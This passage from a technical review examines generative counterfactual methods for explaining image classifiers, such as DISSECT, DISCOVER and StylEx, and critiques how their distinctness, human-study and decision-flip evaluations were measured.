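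They also had to write their own version of the procedure for choosing *K*, *L* and λ. The paper doesn't define when a value has reached a "plateau", so they made assumptions. For threes and eights they got one α, as in the original, but nine numbers in β instead of seven and a λ of 0.001 instead of 0.05. The explanations differed little, which suggests that the method isn't very sensitive to these settings on easy images.

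Verhoeven and colleagues write that including the mutual information always made training more than five times slower than training an ordinary VAE, though their own times give ratios between 4.7 and 6.4. Estimating the mutual information causes the delay. With the original settings for threes and eights, each training step draws 100 values of α and combines each with 25 values of β, so the generator and the classifier must process 2,500 extra images. Training took about 34 minutes in total for tiny digits and a very small classifier, but the time would grow quickly with larger networks.

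An attempt to apply the method to film reviews failed. The ordinary text VAE already took more than five hours to train, so the team tried to add the mutual-information term afterwards, and no model improved for more than three rounds of training. Text VAEs have their own problems, such as decoders that ignore the latent code, so this failure is weak evidence about how the method performs on images. The running times better support the team's conclusion that the method, as implemented, probably works only for small datasets and simple classifiers.

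### DISCOVER and the embryo classifier

DISCOVER is closer to StylEx. Rotem, Gilboa and colleagues (2024) developed it to explain a classifier that separates high-quality from low-quality blastocysts, which are embryos about five days after fertilisation. In fertility treatment, embryologists grade blastocysts by eye to choose which to transfer to the uterus. The team had 11,211 time-lapse videos from three clinics.

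Like StylEx, DISCOVER encodes an image, rebuilds it and then changes one latent number at a time. Rotem and Zaritsky (2024), in *DISentangled Counterfactual Visual interpretER (DISCOVER) generalizes to natural images*, divide its six loss terms into three groups:

- The first two terms combine adversarial training with a perceptual loss of the same kind as LPIPS. They make the rebuilt images realistic and help the pictures change smoothly as a latent number changes.
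- The third penalises any difference between the classifier's scores for the original and the copy, as StylEx's classifier loss does.
- The last three reduce the correlation between latent numbers and tie some of those numbers to the classifier's score.

StylEx has no equivalent of the last group. However, uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. If *u* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *u* and *u*² are uncorrelated, even though *u* completely determines *u*². DISCOVER's latent numbers therefore can't automatically be interpreted causally, as independent ones can in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model.

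After training, DISCOVER ranks the latent numbers by how strongly they correlate with the classifier's score across images. Calculating correlations takes much less computation than measuring effects, as AttFind does, but a latent number might correlate with the score without having much effect on it. A user can check by changing the number and running the classifier on the resulting image.

For the embryos, the highest-ranked latent number corresponded to the size of the blastocyst, which indicates how far it has expanded, and the second to the quality of the trophectoderm, the outer layer of cells. Embryologists already use both features in grading. The team used the embryologists' annotations to link the features to the latent numbers quantitatively, so these interpretations are well supported.

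The third is more interesting because nobody had labelled it. An embryologist who looked at pictures with this number changed thought the difference was in the blastocoel, the fluid-filled cavity inside the blastocyst. The cavity looked denser and more granular in images that the classifier scored highly. The standard grading criteria consider how much the cavity has expanded but not this texture. Medical Xpress' *Computational method sheds light on how AI helps doctors decipher medical images* (2024) calls the property "blastocyst density" and describes it as newly identified. However, embryologists already knew of it. In the same article, the chief executive of AIVF, the company that provided the images, says the feature is important but rarely used in clinics because it is hard to judge by eye. The interpretation rests on expert judgment alone, since there are no annotations to check it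 against.

DISCOVER missed the inner cell mass, the cluster of cells that develops into the fetus. This is surprising because embryologists had used its quality to produce the classifier's training labels. Rotem and colleagues suggest that several other properties may together have contained the same information. If so, the classifier might not have needed the inner cell mass itself. Alternatively, the classifier may have used it, but DISCOVER may have spread it over several latent numbers or failed to draw it properly. Covering the inner cell mass in real images and running the classifier again would help distinguish between these explanations.

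Rotem and Zaritsky later tried DISCOVER on animals and human faces. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the three top-ranked latent numbers changed the size of the nose, the muzzle and the length of the face. For a classifier of male and female faces, they changed the cheeks and jawline, the eyebrows and hair, and the eyes. The correlations with the classifier's score ranged from 0.42 to 0.68 for the faces. For the animals, the top number's correlation is 0.54 in the paper's text but 0.64 in a figure caption. If the text is right, the top two numbers are nearly tied, at 0.54 and 0.53.

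StylEx's cat-and-dog classifier responded to pupils, ears and open mouths, so the two lists have little in common. But they come from different classifiers, and DISCOVER's used images that contained much less information. Rotem and Zaritsky converted the images to greyscale, shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels and trimmed the edges to remove distracting backgrounds. That made shortcuts based on colour impossible and shortcuts based on background less likely, so the experiment was a poor test of whether DISCOVER can find a shortcut.

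### What each design takes for granted

| | DISSECT | Generative causal explanations | DISCOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What separates the controls | A network has to recognise which concept changed the image | The latent numbers are independent, and one group carries the information about the output | A penalty on correlation between latent numbers |
| How the classifier takes part in training | As a requested probability and a loss | Through mutual information with its output | Through the score of the rebuilt image and a link to some latent numbers |
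| What somebody must choose in advance | The number of concepts, the number of levels and the loss weights | The sizes of α and β, and λ | The number of latent numbers, how many to tie to the classifier, and the loss weights |

The number of controls, *K*, matters most in DISSECT, which has no procedure for choosing it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues could choose a suitable *K* because they had designed the experiment themselves. With an unfamiliar classifier, a user who asks for too few concepts will get cues that are mixed together or missing. Asking for too many can split one cue into variants, as with the orange and violet objects, because the disentangler's loss falls whenever the changes look different from each other. A sensible user would train with several values of *K* and see which concepts recur, but each value requires a new generator.

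Because every DISSECT concept has to reach any requested probability, a weak cue may also end up mixed with others. Suppose grey hair can raise the probability of "old" only from 0.2 to 0.5. If the requested probability is 0.9, the generator can add another cue, such as wrinkles, instead of exaggerating the hair. This lowers the classifier loss, and it doesn't raise the disentangler's loss as long as the disentangler can recognise the combination. The other two designs don't require any single latent number to reach a particular probability.

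Their difficulty is that cues for the same class tend to occur together. Cats have slit pupils and pointed ears, so the latent numbers for these cues would be correlated across a collection of cats and dogs. A loss that favours independent or uncorrelated numbers may instead produce one number that changes both cues to make an image "more like a cat", and others for the remaining variation. The problem is worse for shortcuts, which by definition are correlated with the label. If nearly all the pneumonia X-rays in a collection carry a metal token, a single latent number could control both the token and the signs of disease. A user who saw both change would know that the token might matter but not whether the classifier used it.

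O'Shaughnessy and colleagues mention relaxing the independence of the α numbers as future work. They expect measuring the causal effect to remain straightforward and learning suitable latent numbers to be the hard part.

### Later designs

Several newer methods also separate what matters to the classifier from what doesn't. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) first trains a VAE to separate causal factors from spurious ones, much as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do. It then alters the photograph to change the classifier's decision, with a penalty on changes to the spurious factors, and restores the regions that did not need to change. This should produce cleaner counterfactual images, but if the spurious factors include a shortcut that the classifier uses, the penalty will help to hide it.

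*LeapFactual* trains a flow-matching model that takes the classifier's predicted label as an input. Running the flow backwards removes class information from an image's latent code, and running it forwards adds class information back, possibly for a different class. All the class information moves together, so the method doesn't separate one cue from another.

He and Gori's *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) uses StyleGAN2, without a classifier, to separate what two collections of images share from what is particular to each. If the collections are scans of patients and of healthy people, swapping only the particular factors turns a healthy scan into a diseased one. He and Gori present the absence of a classifier as an advantage because the images can't inherit its biases, but someone looking for a classifier's shortcuts wants to see those biases.

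*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) differs most from the other approaches because it separates the properties before anyone has chosen a classifier. It starts from a frozen foundation model, a large network trained for general use, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which turns each image into a list of numbers *z*. A "dictionary" supplies directions in the space of these lists, each meant to represent one visual property, and a diffusion model draws the image for any edited list. If labelled attributes are available, the method rotates the space so that some directions follow the labels. Otherwise, it uses the directions in which the images vary most, which may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

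To explain a classifier, Bender and Morik approximate it by a weighted sum of the numbers in *z*, with weights *w*. They then move along one dictionary direction $v_k$ until the approximate score has the same size but the opposite sign:

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^T z}{w^T v_k}\, v_k$$

If the score $w^T z$ is 1 and the classifier responds fairly strongly to the direction ($w^T v_k = 0.5$), the step is 4 units long. If the response is only 0.01, the step is 200 units long, and the picture may no longer look realistic. DISSECT has a similar weakness when a cue is too weak to reach the requested probability. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, avoid such long steps by stopping at the edge of the range the property covers in the data.

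Bender and colleagues' version can also use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image with a few properties from a very large set. In one demonstration, they used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions to study a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. They ranked the directions by how often an edit flipped the real classifier's prediction and also changed the intended property. Railway tracks, with 40 flips, and graffiti ranked below a direction that altered the body of the car. Earlier researchers had reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were new. The before-and-after pictures showed that the automatic label "tracks" was too broad, because the direction stood for a view straight down a receding track. A common way to explore a dictionary, looking at the images that most strongly activate each direction, led instead to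 a direction for trains in general, which was useless for telling the two classes apart.

With so many directions, nobody has to choose *K* for each classifier, but the relevant cues must again be searched for, this time by ranking the directions. The directions are also limited to what the foundation model encodes. If CLIP barely encodes small deposits on a retina, no direction in its dictionary will add or remove one, even if the classifier under study depends on them.

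## Are the discovered cues distinct from one another?

Six controls may change six different cues, or several of them may change the same cue. Researchers use "distinct" in three senses. It can mean that people can see the difference between two changes, that a neural network can identify from the images which control made the change, or that the classifier under study responds to the two changes separately.

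Cues can look different but have the same effect on a classifier. For example, a classifier that only checks for red should respond in the same way to DISSECT's orange and violet objects. *Explaining in Style* tested StylEx's controls on people, while Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT's with a network. Neither test measures whether the classifier responds to the changes separately.

### Matching animations

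*Explaining in Style* aims for controls that are visually coherent and distinct from one another. A control that widens the pupils of some cats and shortens the ears of others is not coherent, because it has no single effect that a person could describe. Two controls are not distinct if they both widen the pupils.

A matching task tested both properties together. Participants saw four short animations, each showing an image while one style coordinate changed. The two on the left changed the same coordinate, and only one of the two on the right also changed it. Participants had to pick which animation on the right matched those on the left, so guessing would be right half the time.

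The task covered the top six coordinates for each classifier. For comparison, the StylEx team repeated it with six coordinates from a generator trained without the classifier, chosen using Wu and colleagues' label-based ranking.

| Classifier | StylEx | Label-based ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.96 | 0.783 |
| Perceived age | 0.983 | 0.85 |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 0.916 | 0.91 |
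| Cats and dogs | 0.933 | 0.65 |

The gaps are larger than they look because guessing raises low scores more than high ones. If participants guess whenever they cannot see the answer, a score of *s* means they recognised the match in a fraction 2*s* − 1 of the trials. For cats and dogs, that fraction is 87% for StylEx and 30% for the baseline.

The average score can be high even if two coordinates change the same cue. Suppose two of the six coordinates add the same glasses, participants tell every other pair of coordinates apart perfectly, and all pairings appear equally often. Only 2 of the 30 ordered pairings compare the duplicates, and participants would guess correctly on half of those. The average would still be 0.967, slightly above StylEx's score for perceived gender. With three copies of one cue, it would be 0.90. Separate scores for each pair of coordinates would show whether any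 were duplicates.

The task also can't detect a coordinate that mixes two cues. If one coordinate both widens the pupils and drops the ears, people will still match its animations easily.

The baseline differs from StylEx in both the generator's training and the way of choosing coordinates, so either or both could explain StylEx's advantage. The study did not test AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier, so it can't show that classifier-specific training makes the cues easier to tell apart.

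On leaves, the two methods were nearly tied, but the baseline's coordinates had little effect on the classifier. People could tell the baseline's changes apart very well, though most of those changes were not cues the classifier relied on.

### Putting names to the changes

In a second task, a different group of people watched four animations of a single coordinate and described the most prominent change in one to four words. The StylEx team used only faces, cats and dogs because most people know the words to describe them.

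For every StylEx coordinate except one, all the descriptions had a word in common, such as "glasses" for one of the age classifier's coordinates. Only two coordinates had the same most common word. With label-based ranking, fewer than half of the coordinates had a word that everybody used, and two pairs of coordinates had the same most common word.

This is a harder test than matching because participants had no list to choose from, whereas the workers who named the changes made by progressive exaggeration did. But a shared word may describe only where the change happens. The word "eye", like a heatmap, doesn't specify what about the eye has changed. Two coordinates described as "eye" might therefore be different cues, and a coordinate that everybody calls "eye" might still be hard to interpret.

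### Whose pictures did the replications use?

Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated both tasks with 30 people each. Participants matched 94% of the animations correctly for perceived gender and 97.8% for perceived age, close to the original results.

However, Google must have trained the generators behind both the gender and the age animations, since the only generator that van de Geijn and colleagues trained themselves drew handwritten digits. According to the replication, the gender animations came from the team's rebuilt version of StylEx and the age animations from the original paper's supplementary material. These descriptions may have been swapped, because the team also reports that Google released only one trained model, the one for age. The naming task also mixed animations from the rebuilt model with original ones.

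The replication therefore shows that new viewers can tell Google's cues apart, but not that retraining StylEx would produce equally distinct cues. The age test was also slightly smaller than the original, using four coordinates according to the text, although the table's caption gives six.

The naming results give a more detailed picture, because van de Geijn and colleagues list how often the leading words appeared:

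| Images | Most common word | Share of participants | Next most common word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | ear | 90% | right (6%) |
| Cats and dogs | eye | 73% | pupil (16%) |
| Cats and dogs | mouth | 73% | open (30%) |
| Faces | mustache | 93% | facial (7%) |
| Faces | eyebrow | 90% | thick (17%) |
| Faces | glass | 90% | size (13%) |
| Faces | eye | 77% | color (47%) |
| Faces | mouth | 70% | open (40%) |
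| Faces | bright | 37% | skin (30%) |
| Faces | tooth | 30% | lip (10%) |

According to the text, most participants used the same word for each coordinate except skin colour. In the table, "tooth" is also an exception, at only 30%. Most participants named the same part of the face or animal, but far fewer described how it changed. For the cats' and dogs' eyes, 16% mentioned the pupil and 10% the shape.

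Van de Geijn and colleagues go too far in taking the different top words as proof that each attribute is unique. An opening mouth usually reveals teeth, so the coordinates called "mouth" and "tooth" might make overlapping changes. Word counts can also understate agreement, since "bright", "skin" and "light" (27%) could all describe the same change in skin tone.

The other replication, by van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), is a more independent test of the method because they trained their own models, using three datasets. They showed the results to 54 people and concluded that the attributes are distinct and that people can identify them "to a certain degree". Their images had a much lower resolution and poorer quality than Google's, so they warn against comparing the results directly. The study supports the claim that newly trained generators can produce distinguishable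 cues, but it can't confirm scores as high as 0.96.

### Asking a network to identify the concept

Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured distinctness without human participants. Once a generator was fully trained, they trained a new network to identify which concept had produced the change between an original picture and a changed one. They trained this network on three quarters of 10,000 samples and scored it on the rest.

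The face experiment used a deliberately biased smile classifier. In its training images, every smiling face had blond hair or a fringe, and every other face had dark hair and no fringe. DISSECT and EPE-mod (the multi-path version of progressive exaggeration) each had two paths. One of DISSECT's paths mainly turned the hair blond, and the other added a fringe without changing the hair colour. EPE-mod's two paths converged on the same concept.

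The test network's accuracy was 95.0% for DISSECT and 18.7% for EPE-mod. The second figure looks impossible at first, since choosing between two concepts at random should be right half the time. But the network can also decline to name either concept. Precision (the share of its answers that were right) and recall (the share of changes for which it named the right concept) make the result clearer:

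| Images | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | EPE-mod | 45.3% | 49.6% | 30.3% |
| Coloured objects | DISSECT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Skin lesions | EPE-mod | 85.1% | 71.1% | 0.7% |
| Skin lesions | DISSECT | 96.0% | 96.5% | 74.6% |
| Celebrity faces | EPE-mod | 18.7% | 50.0% | 15.2% |
| Celebrity faces | DISSECT | 95.0% | 98.0% | 96.1% |

When the network did predict one of EPE-mod's concepts on the faces, it was right half the time, which is no better than chance. Two paths that made the same change would produce this result.

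### Why 85.1% can mean almost nothing

On the synthetic skin lesions, EPE-mod had an accuracy of 85.1% but a recall of only 0.7%, meaning the network correctly identified about seven of every 1,000 changes. The pictures also show that EPE-mod converged on a single concept, which only vaguely resembled any real sign of melanoma.

The high accuracy is apparently what a network gets if it never identifies a concept. CSVAE, another baseline, is a variational autoencoder that separates label-related properties from the rest. It also scored 85.1% on the lesions, with zero precision and zero recall.

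A likely reason is that the lesion experiment used five concepts. If the network gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each, at most one "yes" is correct for any pair of pictures, so always answering "no" would make at least 80% of the answers right. The face results can't have been counted this way, because with two concepts EPE-mod would then score at least 50%, and its reported score is 18.7%. The accuracy figures from the two experiments are therefore probably not comparable.

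DISSECT also does less well on recall than on accuracy. For its changes to lesions, accuracy was 96.0%, but the network missed about a quarter of the changes. Two of the five concepts changed the colour, which may have made them harder to tell apart.

### Does the test repeat DISSECT's training?

DISSECT's training rewards the generator when a network can tell its concepts apart, and the distinctness test has another network do nearly the same task. EPE-mod had no such reward, so DISSECT had a large built-in advantage on this measure.

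Training a separate network afterwards helps, because the generator might have learned to exploit quirks of the network it trained with, and a new network need not share them. Scoring the new network on pictures it hasn't seen also rules out simple memorisation. But the generator could mark each concept with a faint texture that any new network would learn to spot and people would miss. A high score would then be little evidence that the visible cues are distinct.

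Ghandeharioun and colleagues' other results show that the distinctness score can be high even when the explanation is useless. A modified VAE scored 100% on the coloured objects, but its pictures never changed the classifier's output to "coloured correctly". On faces, raising the weight of the disentangler's loss to 10 ruined the generator, yet distinctness stayed at 96%. A smaller generator whose pictures were nearly always recognisable as fake scored 99.98%, higher than the full-sized one. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside checks that the pictures are realistic and affect the classifier. DISSECT also passes these checks at its normal settings.

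The paper also measures "substitutability", which is further from the training loss, by training a new classifier only on generated pictures and testing it on real ones. If the generated pictures leave out a cue, the new classifier may fail on real images that depend on it. On the coloured objects, a classifier trained on DISSECT's pictures found all the real positives, while one trained on EPE-mod's found only 52.5%, which would be consistent with EPE-mod's pictures missing a colour. But the original progressive exaggeration also discovered only one of the two colours, and a classifier trained on its pictures had a recall of 100%. On faces, DISSECT and EPE-mod had nearly equal accuracies of 91.9% and 91.8%. Substitutability therefore gives little evidence about whether the discovered cues are distinct.

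The better evidence comes from experiments where the designers knew the cues in advance. In DISSECT's pictures, one concept turns the floor cyan and the other turns the object red, and the two biases planted in the smile classifier also appear separately. Measuring the colours in the generated pictures would have tested the first result numerically without relying on a second network. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not run a study with people, which they say would strengthen their findings.

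### Does the classifier treat them separately?

To test whether two controls have separate effects on the classifier, an investigator can change each alone and then both together. If $l_0$ is the logit for the original image, $l_A$ and $l_B$ are the logits after one change, and $l_{AB}$ is the logit after both, the interaction is:

$$I = l_{AB} - l_A - l_B + l_0$$

An interaction of zero means the effects add up. In the Subset selection example, A raised the logit by 3.0, and B then added only 0.1, although B alone raises it by 2.4. The interaction is 0.1 − 2.4 = −2.3, so the two may be copies of one cue.

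They may also be visibly different cues that can replace each other, like the red object and the cyan floor, in which case the interaction would be strongly negative. Conversely, two coordinates might control the same property and still have effects that add up exactly. This would happen if each thickened the eyebrows by a millimetre and the logit rose equally with every millimetre. An investigator therefore needs both the interaction and the pictures.

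Testing all pairs among ten selected coordinates takes only 45 combinations per image, so computing time is not an obstacle, but image quality could be. Van der Vleuten and colleagues found that FID rises with the number of attributes changed in one picture, so part of a joint effect may come from the picture looking less natural.

*Explaining in Style* includes "complementary effects" in its requirement that the attributes change the classifier's output, but it tests that requirement by counting flipped decisions. AttFind removes images once they are explained, which favours cues that work on different images but doesn't show that the classifier responds to those cues separately.

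### Why training can't guarantee separate cues

Unsupervised disentanglement means learning a separate control for each property without labels for any of them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say this is difficult without some additional supervision, citing Locatello and colleagues (2019).

Suppose pictures of cats vary in only two ways, ear shape *a* and pupil width *b*, and that these are independent numbers with standard normal distributions. Now define two new numbers:

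$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

*u* and *v* are also independent and standard normal, and together they determine *a* and *b*. A generator controlled by *u* and *v* can therefore draw exactly the same collection of cats as one controlled by *a* and *b*, but changing *u* alters the ears and pupils together. Comparing the generated images with real ones or checking that the controls are independent can't show which generator is better. More photographs wouldn't help, because both generators already match the data perfectly.

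Researchers can use extra information to choose between equally good ways of separating an image's properties. Ghandeharioun and colleagues list several forms used in earlier work, such as the number of properties that differ between two images, or labels for a few of them. They describe the classifier's probability and gradient as a new form of weak supervision.

The classifier's signal only partly breaks the tie, and it sometimes favours the mixture, as in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' linear case. If the logit in the cat example is *a* + *b*, then *u* has the largest possible effect and *v* has none. EPE-mod's paths converged even though it also had the classifier's signal.

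Adding the disentangler's loss raised distinctness on faces from 18.7% to 36.1% at a weight of 0.01, 82.3% at 0.1 and 96.0% at 1. But this loss doesn't remove the ambiguity either. One concept could change the ears a lot and the pupils a little, while another did the reverse. Both would raise the logit, and a network could easily tell them apart, although each would mix two cues.

StyleGAN2 has a different advantage, which is that each style coordinate controls one feature map. This gives a single coordinate a role that an arbitrary mixture of coordinates doesn't have, and may be why so many single coordinates make changes that people can name. But this is only a tendency, as the missing coordinate for "young" showed.

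One check is to retrain the generator from a different random start and see whether the same cues return, since separate runs could learn different mixtures of cues. Cues that recur would be more credible, though a mixture that the architecture favours could recur too. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state that DISSECT does not guarantee that every concept will be meaningful or that it will find all of a classifier's biases. They leave a method proven to separate concepts to future work.

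## Is changing the top coordinates enough to flip the decision?

People can recognise what a coordinate changes even when the change hardly matters to the classifier, as they did with the label-ranked coordinates for leaves. *Explaining in Style* therefore includes a test without human participants, changing a few top-ranked coordinates and counting how often the predicted class flips. This measures what the paper calls sufficiency.

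### Counting flips

For each classifier, the StylEx team chose 1,000 images at random and changed up to ten top coordinates in each. The most natural reading of the procedure is this:

1. The generator redraws an image with the top coordinate changed, and the classifier scores the result.
2. If the class is still the same, the generator changes the next coordinate as well, and so on up to the tenth.
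3. The image counts as explained if the class flips at any point.

Writing $x_k$ for the image with its top *k* coordinates changed and $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, the score is:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_k) \neq \hat{y}(x)\ \text{for some } k \le 10\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

To flip the decision, an image only has to cross the decision boundary, and some images start much closer to it than others. With two classes, an image with a probability of 0.55 needs a logit change of 0.2 to flip, while one at 0.99 needs a change of 4.6. Singla and colleagues used a stricter standard in their chest X-ray work, requiring the probability to change by more than 0.8.

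The paper doesn't say whether every image gets the same ranked list or its own list from Subset selection. Separate lists would flip more images. The paper also doesn't say whether AttFind had already searched the same 1,000 images. Reusing them could inflate the scores, because the best of 11,520 possible changes may look good by luck, but the inflation is probably small. If none of the changes had a real effect and their results were independent, the highest average over 1,000 images would be about 0.12 standard deviations above zero.

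### Better search or better training?

The team compared StylEx with two alternatives that both used a generator trained without the classifier. One chose the coordinates with AttFind, and the other used Wu and colleagues' label-based ranking. The table leaves out the bird classifier and covers the other six. The last two columns give the differences in percentage points.

| Classifier | Label ranking, ordinary generator | AttFind, ordinary generator | StylEx | Gain from AttFind | Gain from training |
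|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 68.4 | 0.5 |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% | 76.1 | 0.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% | 14.7 | 9.3 |
| Wild cats | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% | 7.1 | 47.8 |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% | 43.6 | 33.0 |
| Retinas | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0 | 100.0 |

On faces, nearly all the improvement comes from AttFind. Classifier-specific training adds half a percentage point for perceived gender, or five of the 1,000 images. A different random sample of that size could easily move either score by a point, so neither face result is evidence that the training helps. An ordinary face generator already has to draw hair, glasses and skin well for the discriminator to accept its images, and those are the cues the age classifier uses.

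On leaves, the generator trained without the classifier drew enough of the disease for AttFind to flip more than half of the decisions. Training with the classifier cut the share that AttFind could not flip from 41.8% to 8.8%. *Explaining in Style* attributes the gains on leaves and retinas to subtle, localised features, which a GAN trained without the classifier is less likely to capture.

This explanation doesn't fit the wild cats. The paper's example is a classifier of lions and cheetahs, which look obviously different, yet wild cats have the second-largest gain from training. The paper doesn't discuss this. Perhaps the ordinary generator drew the animals well but spread the differences between species over many coordinates, and training with the classifier concentrated them in fewer. That would raise the flip rate, but each coordinate might then change several cues at once.

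The team also did not try label-based ranking on StylEx's own generator, so the comparison doesn't show how much AttFind matters once the classifier has been used in training. One passage in the paper suggests that the ordinary generator was a standard StyleGAN2 with no encoder. If so, it could not have redrawn the same 1,000 photographs, and part of each difference might come from using different images.

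The table also reports only one score for each combination, with no repeated training runs. Van de Geijn and colleagues found training volatile even on small images of handwritten digits. The reconstruction error stayed high for a long time and then dropped suddenly, and in some runs it did not drop within 50,000 steps. They suspected that success in replicating StylEx might depend partly on chance. Chance could plausibly explain some of the 9-point gain on cats and dogs. It is less likely to explain the larger gains, but only repeated runs could settle that.

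### A generator that drew only healthy retinas

The retina result, from 0% to 100%, is the strongest in the table. "Explaining in Style" reports that, on inspection, the images from the generator trained without the classifier had collapsed to a single class, "healthy".

AttFind can only select from changes that the generator can draw. Starting from a healthy retina, it might find coordinates that alter the brightness or the blood vessels and slightly raise the logit for diabetic macular edema. If no coordinate adds exudates or another sign strong enough to change the classifier's decision, the retina will still be classified as healthy even after the best ten coordinates are changed. There were no generated diseased retinas to start from for the opposite change, from diseased to healthy.

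The team probably counted flips by comparing the class of each edited picture with that of an unedited picture from the same generator. If they had compared it with the class of the original photograph, a diseased retina would have counted as flipped whenever the generator redrew it without the disease. The score would then have been roughly the share of diseased retinas in the sample, rather than exactly 0%. Comparing with the generator's unedited pictures is better because it doesn't count flips caused by redrawing as effects of the coordinate.

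This result shows that a generator can be useless for explaining a classifier even if its pictures look like retinas. It is weaker evidence that the generator must train on the classifier's output. A generator may fail to produce a class because that class is rare in the training images. Showing it diseased retinas more often or using an encoder with a strong reconstruction loss might have helped, but the ablation tested neither.

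### Ten coordinates or forty

In StylEx, changing ten coordinates flipped the classifier's decision on only 25% of the cat and dog images, but changing forty flipped it on 94%. *Explaining in Style* attributes this to the large visual differences between the two classes.

Suppose the classifier gives an image a 0.999 probability of being a cat, so the logit has to fall by 6.9 before the class flips. If changing each coordinate lowers the logit by 0.3, changing ten lowers it by 3.0, and the probability of "cat" is still 0.98. Flipping the class takes 24 coordinates.

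The generator's design may add to the difficulty. When AttFind changes one coordinate, all the others keep the values computed for the original photograph. A cat's face differs from a dog's in the eyes, ears, muzzle and fur, so after ten changes many other coordinates still produce cat features. A healthy retina may differ from a diseased one in only a few deposits, which ten coordinates could easily control.

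So StylEx can choose the right cues and still get a low score if the classifier is very confident or uses many cues. For the same reason, the scores are a poor guide to which of the six classifiers StylEx explained best. Two classifiers could use identical cues and get different scores because one usually gives probabilities near 0.9 and the other near 0.999.

The number of coordinates needed also depends on the step size. If effects were proportional to the step, doubling every step would give five coordinates the same effect as ten. The paper doesn't give the step sizes, so "ten" and "forty" are hard to interpret on their own.

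Forty coordinates are less than 1% of the 5,760 that control feature maps, but they are too many for a useful explanation. Participants in the matching task saw only the top six. The other 34 might repeat earlier cues or make changes that nobody could name, and an image with all forty changes may show little more than a cat turned into a dog. The paper also doesn't report a forty-coordinate score for the ordinary generator, so the 94% can't be credited to classifier-specific training.

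### What happens to the pictures

Changing more coordinates flips more decisions but may also make the pictures less realistic. Van der Vleuten and colleagues tested this on the models they trained themselves and found that FID, for which lower is better, rose with the number of attributes changed. They also measured sufficiency and concluded that their results support the original claim.

This is useful evidence because the models were new. Van de Geijn and colleagues did not measure flip rates, and they ran out of time to use AttFind on the digit model they had trained. Van der Vleuten and colleagues' results support the general claim that a few attributes can flip decisions, but their images were poorer, so the results can't confirm a figure such as 91.2% for leaves.

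The rise in FID probably reflects a loss of quality, but FID compares whole collections, so it can rise even if every picture looks real. If an edit added convincing glasses to every face, the edited collection would contain far more glasses than the real one, and its average activations would shift. Each further attribute would shift them more. To separate the two causes, an investigator could compare the edited faces with real faces that have the same attributes, or ask people to pick out the edited pictures.

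The trade-off matters most for the cats and dogs, which needed four times as many changes to reach a high score. A flip rate is much more informative alongside a measure of how realistic the same images are. If two methods both flip 90% of the images, the one whose flipped images still look like photographs gives better evidence about how the classifier treats photographs.

### Enough to flip, but not necessarily needed

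Showing that a set of changes is enough to alter the decision doesn't show that those cues are necessary or that the classifier uses no others.

If a classifier calls a leaf sick when it has brown spots *or* a yellow base, adding spots to a healthy leaf is enough to flip the decision. But removing the spots won't flip a leaf that also has a yellow base, and many of the leaves classified as sick may have no spots to remove. A flip from healthy to sick is therefore easier to produce than one from sick to healthy. *Explaining in Style* gives one combined figure for each classifier, so its score of 91.2% on leaves could hide a large difference between the two directions. Only the score on retinas shows how each direction did, because 100% means that every flip worked in both.

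Some of the changes in a successful set may also be unnecessary. Suppose an image needs a logit change of 3.0, and the top four coordinates contribute 2.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.2. The class flips when the fourth is added, but the first and fourth would have been enough together. A simple way to remove unnecessary changes is to undo each change in turn and restore it only if the class flips back. This takes at most ten more redrawings for an image with ten changes and would give the user a shorter explanation.

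A high sufficiency score can also mislead readers into thinking the list is complete. AttFind may leave out a shortcut when a sensible cue explains the same images, and the score won't show the omission. If adding or removing exudates always flips a retina classifier's decision, sufficiency will be 100% even if the classifier also relies on a colour cast from one hospital's camera.

An investigator could look for cues like this by excluding the top ten coordinates and running AttFind again on the rest. If the next ten also flip most of the decisions, either the classifier has other evidence available or the generator has several controls for the same cue. Looking at the pictures would help to distinguish these cases. The second search would need almost no extra computation because the first already recorded the logit changes.

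The face results show that sufficiency scores can't be used to choose between explanations. For each of two generators, one trained with the classifier and one without, changing ten coordinates flipped about 83% of the decisions on perceived gender. The scores would look the same whether the two lists of coordinates contained the same cues or quite different ones.

### The missing control

Changing any ten coordinates by a large amount might flip many decisions. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may respond unpredictably to distorted ones, and a distorted picture still counts as explained if its predicted class changes.

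One control is to choose ten coordinates at random, move them equally far relative to each coordinate's normal spread, and count the flips. Many random coordinates would affect only a small part of the background, so the random pictures might still change less than the ones AttFind produced. A fair test would therefore also match the overall visual change, for example with LPIPS. StylEx's 83.2% on perceived gender would be impressive if random sets flipped 5% of the decisions, but if they flipped 60%, much of the score would come from disturbing the picture.

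*Explaining in Style* reports no such control, and neither do van de Geijn and colleagues. Van der Vleuten and colleagues do not list one among the five aims of their replication. Similarly, Atad and colleagues did not match the step sizes when they measured flip rates for EigenFind.

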